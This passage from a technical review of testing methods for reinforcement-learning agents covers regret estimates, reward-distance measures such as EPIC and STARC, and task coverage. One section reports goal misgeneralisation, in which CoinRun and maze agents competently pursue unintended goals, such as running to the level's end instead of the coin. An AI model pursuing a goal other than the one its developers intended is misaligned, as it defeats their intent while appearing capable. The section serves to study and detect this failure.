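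*Unsupervised environment design* is their name for letting a program choose an environment's free parameters to suit the agent's current policy. They prove that if every outcome is clearly either a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds on every solvable task, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds on every solvable task.

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates the best possible return by training a second agent, the antagonist, on the same mazes. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return over several runs minus the first agent's average return. The program that generates the mazes receives this estimated regret as its reward, so it gains nothing from an impossible maze.

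The estimate is too low when a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, because both get zero and the estimated regret is therefore zero. It can be too high when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, chosen at random on each run, and the agent can open only one. No policy can succeed more than half the time, so an agent that guesses has no regret. But the antagonist has a 94% chance of guessing right at least once in four runs, which makes the estimated regret about 0.44.

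To estimate the regret of a task, FARR trains a new policy to solve it, much as AdMRL does. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation. With a fixed amount of it, more accurate estimates leave fewer tasks that can be evaluated.

### Cheaper estimates of regret

Many later methods estimate regret from the agent's own records. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a task and subtracts the return its value function predicts. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted. Both scores tend to be low for solvable tasks on which the agent always fails, which are the tasks a tester would most want to find.

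In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked these scores on 2,500 navigation tasks, with equal numbers from each band of success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favour tasks that the agent had already mastered. They propose training instead on tasks with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate; this value is highest for tasks that the agent solves half the time. It works well for training but would be a poor guide for a tester, because it is zero for tasks that the agent never solves.

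In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) look for tasks that turn out worse than the agent predicted. Their example is a maze with a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, but in a few it has to find a key first. Their score compares what the agent achieved with the highest return it predicted along the way. In an environment without randomness, an agent that correctly predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 halfway through has a regret of at least 0.5.

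However, if the prediction of 0.8 is wrong, an unsolvable maze can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any task that the agent has never solved. For a tester, this has the same drawback as DRED's filter. *TRACED* (2025) corrects a different error by adding to positive value loss a term for how badly the agent's model predicts the next state.

### Testing on the worst sampled tasks

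Regret is simpler to measure when the tester can check whether a task is solvable, for example by running a standard path-finding program on a maze. If success gives a return of 1 and failure 0, and a perfect agent would always succeed, regret equals the agent's failure rate.

To test an agent, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable tasks, ran the agent ten times on each and selected the few per cent on which it performed worst. They then ran the agent again on the selected tasks and reported only the new results.

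The agent must be tested again on the tasks where it did worst, because choosing the worst results also selects for bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, so that no task is harder than another. If it attempts each of 10,000 tasks ten times, its average success rate on the worst 1% will be about 58%. In new attempts at those 100 tasks, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

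In single-agent navigation, the training methods had similar average success rates over all the sampled tasks but differed clearly on the worst ones. Because the test uses a random sample, it also measures how common the bad tasks are, which a free search does not. But the test can miss failures that occur on fewer than about one task in 10,000.

### The CoinRun experiment

Some failures are easy to miss because the agent still behaves competently. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin.

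In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same behaviour. In the test, the coin was somewhere else, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

This shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but it could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The agent's value function was highest just before the wall, so the value function had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had.

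Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right, without looking at the coin, got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate alone would have been misleading because it looks like partial success. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

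A better test would put the coin where an agent running to the right can't touch it by accident, and record where the agent goes. Ten such levels would reveal more about the agent's goal than thousands of levels with randomly placed coins, because a program that can't see the coin can pass more than half of the random levels.

Sometimes the developer has to decide which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the developer cared about shape rather than colour, but the training reward did not specify which.

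### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do as well as possible on the substitute goal and still do badly on the intended one. It shows why ordinary training may not correct the wrong goal when such levels are rare. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, failing on all of them lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.01. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average return can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

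Minimising the worst-case regret removes this possibility in theory. The agent's regret on the distinguishing levels counts in full, however rare they are, so an agent within 0.01 of the optimum can't do badly on them. This guarantee covers only levels the search can choose, and only if the reward on those levels is correct.

The experiments used three grid games, including a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the third game, about 1% was enough. (In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly.) Methods that favoured high-regret levels usually picked distinguishing levels more often than chance, and in the cheese maze agents trained with any of these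 methods learned the right goal at 1%.

Results depended heavily on the quality of the regret estimate. ACCEL, which makes small edits to high-regret levels, did well in all three games when it was given the best possible return, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. When it estimated that return from the returns the agent had achieved, it did worse than random training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so agents rarely got a high return there by chance. The estimate of the best return was therefore too low, which made the regret look small.

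### Why a large test set can miss them

A tester who draws levels at random, like an agent that trains on them, may never see a distinguishing level. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a test of 10,000 random levels has a 90% chance of containing none, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 300,000 levels. Even then, the failures that reveal the agent's goal are easy to overlook. If the agent fails on 2% of levels for ordinary reasons, such as running into a monster, those few failures are mixed in with about 6,000 others.

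In CoinRun's original training setup, essentially none of the levels are distinguishing, so testing on more levels from the same generator would not reveal the problem. Widening the range of coin positions in training can help even if it doesn't cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, agents kept relying on the goal's usual location until the range of training positions was quite large.

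A tester who suspects a particular substitute goal can build distinguishing levels directly. Regret search is more useful when nobody has thought of the substitute, because it needs only the intended reward. But it can find only levels that the generator can produce. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues left all distinguishing levels out of the training distribution, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal only if its edits could create such levels. In CoinRun, a search could find the failure only after someone made the coin's position adjustable.

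## Measuring the distance between generated and training tasks

A generator may produce few tasks that are new to the agent, even when testers search for the hardest ones. Testers therefore have to check how far the generated tasks are from the training tasks before using them as a test. The strict definition of out-of-distribution does not measure this distance, so testers need a way to measure the distance between two tasks and a way to compare a whole set of generated tasks with the training distribution.

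### Distance between task parameters

The simplest distance between two tasks is the distance between their parameters, which can be computed without a model or a training run. For example, a goal at radius 0.6 is 0.1 from the edge of the training disc.

This distance may not reflect how much the required behaviour differs, though. If a long wall runs along the edge of the disc, a goal 0.1 behind it requires a completely different route from a goal 0.1 in front of it. When tasks differ in several parameters, the tester also has to decide how to weight them, such as what change in friction should count as much as a one-kilogram change in torso mass.

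*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts measures of the distance between tasks into two groups. Model-based measures compare the tasks' rewards, dynamics or states. Performance-based measures compare the policies that agents learn, or how much practice on one task speeds up learning another. The survey notes that it is hard to settle on one comprehensive measure. Performance-based measures can also make a tester's reasoning circular. If a task counts as distant because agents trained on other tasks do badly on it, its distance cannot explain why they do badly.

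### Different rewards with the same best policies

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading. Suppose one reward function is $R$ and another is

$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. The two can differ at every single step and still have exactly the same best policies.

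Multiplying by $\lambda$ rescales every return without changing their order. The other two terms are called *potential shaping*. When we add them up over an episode, each intermediate state's $\Phi$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The robot cannot change its starting state $s_0$, and in an endless episode discounting shrinks the other term to zero.

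For the robot looking for a goal, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring discounting, the robot then gains 0.01 reward for every 0.01 it moves towards the goal and loses 0.01 for every 0.01 it moves away. The extra gains and losses from a detour cancel out, so walking straight to the goal is still best.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ordinary distance between reward functions is an unreliable measure of how differently they rank policies. The distance is large between $R$ and $1000R$, which rank all policies in the same order, and small between $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$, which rank them in opposite orders.

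### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove both kinds of difference before comparing. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\,\bar\mu$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in an independently drawn random state, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$ over random states. The formula adds the average reward for leaving the new state $s'$, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state $s$. Any shaping in $R$ appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, which removes differences of scale, and turns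 it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that such a measure is a *pseudometric* rather than a true metric, because two different reward functions can have a distance of 0.

In one example on a three-by-three grid, two reward functions, "Path" and "Cliff", have the same best policy when every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under "Cliff" takes a safer route, accepting a small penalty to avoid a large one. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27. The distance is useful to a tester who also plans to change the dynamics, because rewards that look equivalent in the training environment may not be equivalent in the new one.

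EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If an agent uses the best policy for $R_B$ when the real reward is $R_A$, it loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ is at least 1, and is larger when the sample contains few of the steps that the two best policies take. The guarantee is very loose. If all rewards are 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below $1/(8K)$. With nine cells, five actions and evenly spread samples, $K$ could be as high as 405, so the distance may need to be below about 0.0003.

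In practice, the distance predicts returns much better than the guarantee implies. Gleave and colleagues trained agents on learned reward functions for a maze and scored the agents on the true reward. Agents trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one had average returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. For two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, the average returns were −27 and −31.

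### Where EPIC misleads

The measured distance depends on which steps are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage", which matches the true reward except for a larger value at a spot that neither random nor expert play usually reaches. With steps from random play, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, lower than for any of the learned rewards, yet agents trained on it had an average return of −30. With steps from a mixture of random and expert play, which did reach the spot, the distance rose to 0.40.

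A distance measure based on sampled training steps is likely to miss differences between generated tasks outside the training range, because their rewards may lie where the training data contain no steps. If all the sampled steps are inside the disc, the rewards for goals at radius 0.6 and radius 0.9 are both zero throughout the sample, so no measure based on that sample can separate the two tasks.

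The standard form also causes a problem for learned rewards because it averages over independently drawn pairs of states, some of which are jumps that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. A decoder trained on recorded play has not been fitted to such jumps either.

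EPIC is also a poor measure of the distance between hidden goals. Suppose the sample covers the floor well, each goal area takes up 1% of the sampled states, and the reward is 1 inside that area and 0 elsewhere. The rewards for any two goals that don't overlap then have a correlation of −0.01, so their distance is 0.71 whether the goals are next to each other or on opposite sides of the disc. EPIC can therefore be used to check that a generated goal is new, but not to measure how far it is from the training goals.

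Two rewards with an EPIC distance of zero may still test an agent differently. In the example above, the distance between the shaped and original rewards is zero because the best policy for a robot that knows the goal is the same under both. But a robot that has to find the goal will do far better with the shaped reward, which leads it there step by step, than with the original, which makes it search. Rescaling also matters for agents such as RL², which receive the reward as an input to their network and may react badly to a 100 if they have only ever received 0 or 1.

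### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. The average runs over the next states that the dynamics can actually produce. After dividing each standard form by its size, STARC measures the distance between them.

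This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order, not only the best ones. It also gives upper and lower bounds on regret. If the distance is small, moving to a policy that $R_2$ ranks higher can lose only a small part of the available return under $R_1$. If it is large, some such move loses a lot. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. The results were less usable in a simulated robot arm, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the opposite reward at 1.71 instead of 2. Noise seems to pull every estimate towards the value for unrelated rewards, about 1.41, although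 Skalse and colleagues suggest that it makes all the estimates too large. The order was still right, so a tester could use such estimates to rank generated tasks, but a distance of 0.9 would not be evidence that a task is new.

Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the dynamics, so a comparison in one simulator may not hold in another.

### Distances that include the dynamics

EPIC and STARC compare rewards only. TAVT, which has to imagine changes in dynamics as well, needs a distance that covers both. For two tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$ and $\mathcal{T}_j$, Kim and colleagues define

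$$d(\mathcal{T}_i,\mathcal{T}_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)\right| + \eta\,W_2\big(P_i(\cdot|s,a),P_j(\cdot|s,a)\big)\right].$$

$D$ is the stored experience, $R$ and $P$ are each task's rewards and dynamics, and $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the dynamics count. $W_2$ is a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, $W_2$ is the distance between the two next states. When the same push moves a light robot to 0.05 and a heavy one to 0.02, that step contributes $0.03\eta$.

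The formula suits TAVT's purpose of arranging latent vectors by similarity. As a test of novelty, it has the same weakness as EPIC, because it averages over stored experience and can miss differences that appear only outside it. It also treats two tasks as different when their rewards differ only in scale. During training, the decoder predicts the rewards and next states used in the formula, so the distances are only as accurate as those predictions.

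The average can also be small when two tasks require very different policies. For example, two hidden-goal tasks may give the same reward at 98% of stored steps, so $d$ is only 0.02, even though the best policy for one earns no reward on the other.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use a distance that looks ahead. It compares state $s$ in one task with state $s'$ in another:

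$$d(s,s') = \max_a\left\{\left|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)\right| + \gamma\,W_1\big(P_1(\cdot|s,a),P_2(\cdot|s',a);\,d\big)\right\}$$

The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the formula because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that could follow them. Tao and colleagues calculate it by starting with $d=0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. They prove that the best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most $d(s,s')$. They also derive a limit on the loss when a policy moves from one task to the other, which combines the distance with the policy's regret on its original task. The calculation covers every pair of states, so for a robot with continuous joint angles a tester would have to group or sample the states first.

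### Distances between task distributions

The tester has to compare the generator's task distribution $q$ with the training distribution $p$. Three measures are commonly used for this.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one set of tasks:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move tasks to turn $p$ into $q$:

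$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\lambda}\left[d(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a plan that pairs tasks from $p$ with tasks from $q$, and $d$ can be any distance between two tasks.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over tasks from $p$, of the logarithm of how much more likely the task is under $p$ than under $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

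Suppose 90% of generated goals follow the robot's training distribution and 10% lie on a circle outside the disc. The table compares a circle of radius 0.6 with one of radius 50, using the ordinary distance between goals for $d$:

| Measure | Circle at radius 0.6 | Circle at radius 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.035 | 4.98 |
| KL(training ‖ generated) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
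| KL(generated ‖ training) | infinite | infinite |

Only the Wasserstein distance depends on where the new goals are. This also holds for the rings on which Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR. Every ring lies entirely outside the disc, so the total variation is always 1 and both KL divergences are always infinite. The Wasserstein distance rises from 0.275 for the innermost ring to 0.425 for the outermost.

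A program can estimate the Wasserstein distance from two lists of tasks, but the KL divergence requires probability densities. If no generated goal exactly matches a training goal, comparing the two lists directly gives an infinite KL divergence, even if the same generator produced both. However, the KL divergence does not depend on units or on the choice of $d$, whereas switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 100.

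### What a limit on the KL divergence permits

DiAMetR limits KL(training ‖ generated) to a value $\epsilon$. To find out what this permits, suppose that a share $m$ of generated tasks lies outside the training range and the rest follow the training distribution. Inside the range, $q(x) = (1-m)\,p(x)$. Outside it, $p(x)=0$, so those tasks add nothing to the integral. Therefore

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{(1-m)\,p(x)}\,dx = -\ln(1-m).$$

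Any other arrangement of the tasks inside the range would make the divergence larger, so limiting the divergence to $\epsilon$ means that at most a fraction $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ of the tasks can lie outside the range. That is 9.5% for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 55% for $\epsilon = 0.8$. The limit doesn't restrict how far outside the range these tasks lie, so they could all be at radius 0.6 or all at radius 50.

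The opposite divergence, KL(generated ‖ training), is infinite whenever $m$ is above zero, so any finite limit on it rules out every task outside the range. Ajay and colleagues introduce their method with a limit in this direction, without specifying the type of divergence, but use the other direction in the algorithm. With the KL divergence, the method can prepare for new goals only if the limit is in the direction the algorithm uses. Their simplified analysis uses total variation, under which $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of tasks outside the range, so 0.8 would permit 80%.

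### Limits on latent vectors

DiAMetR's limit applies to latent vectors, where the training distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $k$ coordinates. Stretching it by a factor of $s$ gives a divergence of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,s^2I)\big) = k\left(\ln s + \frac{1}{2s^2} - \frac12\right).$$

Doubling the standard deviation in two dimensions therefore gives a distance of $2\,(0.693 + 0.125 - 0.5) \approx 0.64$. The share of latent vectors more than 3 units from the centre rises from 1.1% to 32%. Moving the centre by 1.13 units without changing the standard deviation would give the same distance.

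The same stretch uses more of the limit when there are more coordinates. In ten dimensions, a limit of 0.64 allows a stretch of only 1.32, so the same $\epsilon$ allows different amounts of stretching in models with different numbers of coordinates. If the decoder ignores a coordinate, stretching the curve along it uses up part of the limit without producing new tasks.

A Gaussian gives every latent vector nonzero density, so tasks that would otherwise be out-of-support have low density in latent space instead. Even the reverse divergence is finite, at 1.61 for a two-dimensional Gaussian with its standard deviation doubled.

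Any set of latent vectors with zero probability under the original curve still has zero probability after the adversary stretches or shifts the curve. If latent vectors drawn from the original curve never decoded into a goal outside the disc, stretching the curve would not produce one either. DiAMetR's imagined goals outside the disc must therefore come from latent vectors that the prior could already produce, though rarely, and that the adversary makes common.

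### Checking generated tasks in practice

The formulas above need densities or accurate rewards, which a tester may not have. There are rougher checks.

**Plots of latent vectors.** A tester can encode play from both training tasks and real held-out tasks and plot the results. Kim and colleagues did this for the robot with held-out goals in a ring between two groups of training goals. VariBAD and LDM separated the training tasks but scattered the held-out ones or put their directions out of order. TAVT arranged both kinds by goal position. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two by keeping close neighbours together. It does not preserve larger distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not mean a wide gap between tasks. Even exact latent distances can mislead, because Jeong and colleagues found held-out body masses closer to the centre than the training ones.

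**Prediction error on real held-out tasks.** The tester gives the decoder the latent vector of a real task that was not in training, and compares the decoder's predicted rewards and next states with the true ones. TAVT's decoder did well on this check. A small error is evidence that imagined tasks in that region of latent space are accurate, but not that they are new. The check also requires real tasks from that region, and a tester who has those may not need imagined ones.

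**A classifier.** The tester trains a network to tell generated tasks from training tasks and then tries it on tasks that it has not trained on. With equal numbers of both, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}(p,q)}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier found no difference between generated and training tasks. If 10% of generated tasks lie outside the training range and the rest follow the training distribution, even the best possible classifier reaches only 55%. On 200 tasks, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the test could easily miss this difference. The individual tasks that the classifier most confidently labels as generated would be more informative than the average accuracy.

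High accuracy is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be detecting either new goals or the decoder's blurred rewards. To rule out the second explanation, the tester can rebuild the generated tasks in the real simulator, where possible, and give the classifier records of real play from both the generated and training tasks.

TAVT's discriminator resembles such a classifier, but it serves to train the decoder to produce realistic records. The gap between its average scores for real and imagined records roughly estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, up to a constant factor, and the decoder trains to close that gap. A small gap therefore suggests that the imagined records look realistic, but a tester cannot use the gap to show that the tasks are new.

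### Limits on the generalisation gap

In theory, the divergence between two task distributions also limits how much an agent's return can fall. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the expected generalisation gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,p_{\text{test}})} + \sqrt{\frac{2I_1}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2I_2}{n}}\right).$$

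The first term is the mismatch between the distributions. $I_1$ measures how strongly the agent's shared parameters depend on the particular $n$ training tasks, and $I_2$ measures how strongly its adapted policies depend on those tasks. The second term shrinks with more training tasks, but the third stays above zero even with unlimited tasks because the agent still has to adapt to each one. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and training tasks drawn independently from one distribution.

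When 10% of test tasks lie outside the training range and the rest follow the training distribution, the first term is 46% of the highest possible return. The shift can lower the average return by at most 10% of the highest possible return, because the other tasks have not changed. Once more than 39% of test tasks lie outside the range, the first term exceeds the highest possible return and the limit is useless. The first term is infinite for a test set entirely outside the training range, such as DiAMetR's rings.

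Liu also splits the mismatch into parts for starting states, dynamics and rewards, to identify which of them causes the gap. The split works only if the rewards are noisy, because the KL divergence between two different fixed numbers is infinite. The robot's reward at any spot is exactly 0 or 1, so moving the goal makes the reward part infinite.

To avoid infinite values, Liu derives a second result for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and are tested on a narrower selection from it. Adding training tasks may not help such an agent unless enough of them resemble the test tasks. This result stays finite because every test task could also have appeared in training, so it does not apply to goals outside the disc.

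## Measuring how much of a task space is covered

*Coverage* is the share of a stated target set of tasks that lies close to at least one generated task. Generated tasks can all be new to the agent and still leave most new tasks untested. For example, if every generated goal lies at radius 0.6 due north of the robot's starting point, all of them are outside the training disc, but none of them test the agent on goals to the south.

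### Target set, distance and tolerance

To calculate coverage, a tester chooses a set $T$ of target tasks, a distance $d$ between tasks, and a tolerance $r$, the largest distance at which one task can stand in for another. The coverage of a set $G$ of generated tasks is

$$\text{Coverage}(G) = \frac{\left|\{t \in T : \min_{g \in G} d(t,g) \le r\}\right|}{|T|}.$$

A coverage figure means little without these three choices, because dropping the most distant targets or widening the tolerance would raise it.

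Unlike the distance between two task distributions, coverage doesn't measure how often the generator produces each task. Suppose the targets are goals in the ring between radius 0.5 and 0.7, and a generator places 99% of its goals inside the disc and spreads the rest evenly over the ring. The total variation distance between the generator's distribution and an even spread over the ring is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But if the generator produces 100,000 goals, about 1,000 of them fall in the ring, so nearly every target is within 0.05 of a generated goal.

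Coverage also differs from diversity, which compares the generated tasks with one another and needs no targets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise a coverage measure for neural networks that actually measures spread. If two test inputs produce the values 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a maximum so that testers know when to stop. The share of targets within a tolerance meets all three conditions.

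An impossible task may lie very close to a target, so only valid tasks should count towards coverage.

### The gap between two ranges of speed

Lee and Chung trained their running robot on target speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5. The table shows how far each of five target speeds between these ranges is from the nearest training speed, before and after adding training tasks at speeds 1 and 2.

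| Target speed | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The largest of these distances, the *coverage radius*, falls from 1.25 to 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.25, coverage rises from 40% to 100%. With a tolerance of 0.2, coverage is zero before and after, even though three of the five targets are now much closer to a training task. The coverage radius does not require a tolerance, so it is worth reporting alongside the coverage percentage.

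The radius still depends on the targets. If the targets include every speed from 0.5 to 3, then even with the two added tasks, speeds 1.5 and 2.5 are 0.5 away from the nearest task.

Coverage also depends on whether the new tasks are for training or testing. If 1 and 2 are the only test speeds, the training speeds no longer count toward coverage, and the target at 2.75 is 0.75 away from the nearest test speed. Adding a third test speed at 2.5 would bring the radius back to 0.25.

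### What a small radius guarantees

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) proves a link between the coverage radius of the training tasks and regret. The proof assumes that moving any fixed policy from one task to another changes its return by at most $L$ times the distance between the tasks, and that the agent's regret on every training task is at most $\varepsilon$.

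Take a test task at distance $d$ from the nearest training task. The best policy for the test task would lose at most $Ld$ if it moved to the training task, and there it could beat the agent by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving the agent from the training task to the test task costs it at most another $Ld$. Therefore

$$\text{Regret on the test task} \le \varepsilon + 2Ld.$$

Suppose the running robot's reward at each step is minus the difference between its actual and target speeds. Changing the target by 0.25 then changes the return over 200 steps by at most 50, so $L$ is 200. The additional regret is at most 500 for a radius of 1.25 and at most 100 for a radius of 0.25.

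A tester who measures the agent's return directly can use the same assumption to bound the return on any target task. It is at least the return on the nearest test task minus $Ld$.

The guarantee is nearly useless for hidden goals. One distance that Hidaoui and colleagues propose is the largest difference in reward at any state and action. Like the EPIC distance, it is the same for any two goal areas that don't overlap, however far apart they are. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly.

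The experiments used recorded data from teams of simulated agents. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average return on held-out tasks by 5.4 in a warehouse, 3.2 in a combat game, 2.9 in a game about connecting points on a grid, and 1.3 in a foraging game. In the warehouse, adding data from the same tasks helped much less than adding tasks.

This fits the theory, but their measurements of coverage add little support. They describe each task by a few hand-picked properties and report that coverage rises as they add training tasks. Coverage measured this way cannot fall, because adding a task never increases the distance to the nearest one. It also did not predict how much returns improved. Coverage rose steeply in the foraging game, where returns improved least, and levelled off early in the connecting game, where returns nearly tripled.

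### Counting filled cells

Another approach divides the task space into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one generated task. The grid can also describe what happens during the test. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the kinds of behaviour an agent shows and, separately, the kinds that include at least one failure.

The result depends heavily on the size of the cells. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, a program that searches for failures, and measures what share of the state space's cells its tests reach. For one driving agent, the share was 8.0% with 5 bins for each number in the state, 3.4% with 10 bins and almost zero with 100. The ranking of the two competing methods also changed with the number of bins, although some of these differences were within the margin of error. A coverage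 of 8% therefore can't be judged good or bad on its own, and coverage figures are only comparable if they use the same grid.

### Choosing tasks to increase coverage

*Farthest-point selection*, which Pan used to choose TAPE's test rules, repeatedly picks the target farthest from the tasks already picked. Its radius is at most twice the smallest radius possible with the same number of tasks. To see why, let $R$ be the radius after $k$ picks. These picks and the target farthest from them are $k+1$ tasks, all at least $R$ apart. Any other choice of $k$ tasks must use one task to cover two of these, and that task is at least $R/2$ from one of them.

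The speed example reaches this limit. Starting from the training speeds, farthest-point selection picks 1.75 and then either 1.25 or 2.25, which leaves one target at a distance of 0.5. Choosing 1 and 2 instead leaves no target farther away than 0.25.

A similar procedure works when the targets are items on a list. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) selects tasks for language-model agents that explore simulated rooms. It repeatedly adds the task that takes the agent to the most rooms and objects not yet covered, until all of them are covered.

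### How the number of tasks grows

Suppose every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and a generated task covers a target if they differ by at most 0.1 in each parameter. For one parameter, five tasks are enough, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Two parameters require 25 tasks, and $d$ parameters require $5^d$, which is 3,125 for five parameters and almost 10 million for ten. No arrangement can use fewer tasks, because each task covers at most $0.2^d$ of the space.

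Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a simulated humanoid whose starting pose and velocities take 47 numbers to describe. Trying just two values of each would require $2^{47}$ tests, or about 140 trillion. (They give the figure as about $10^{11}$, which is too low.)

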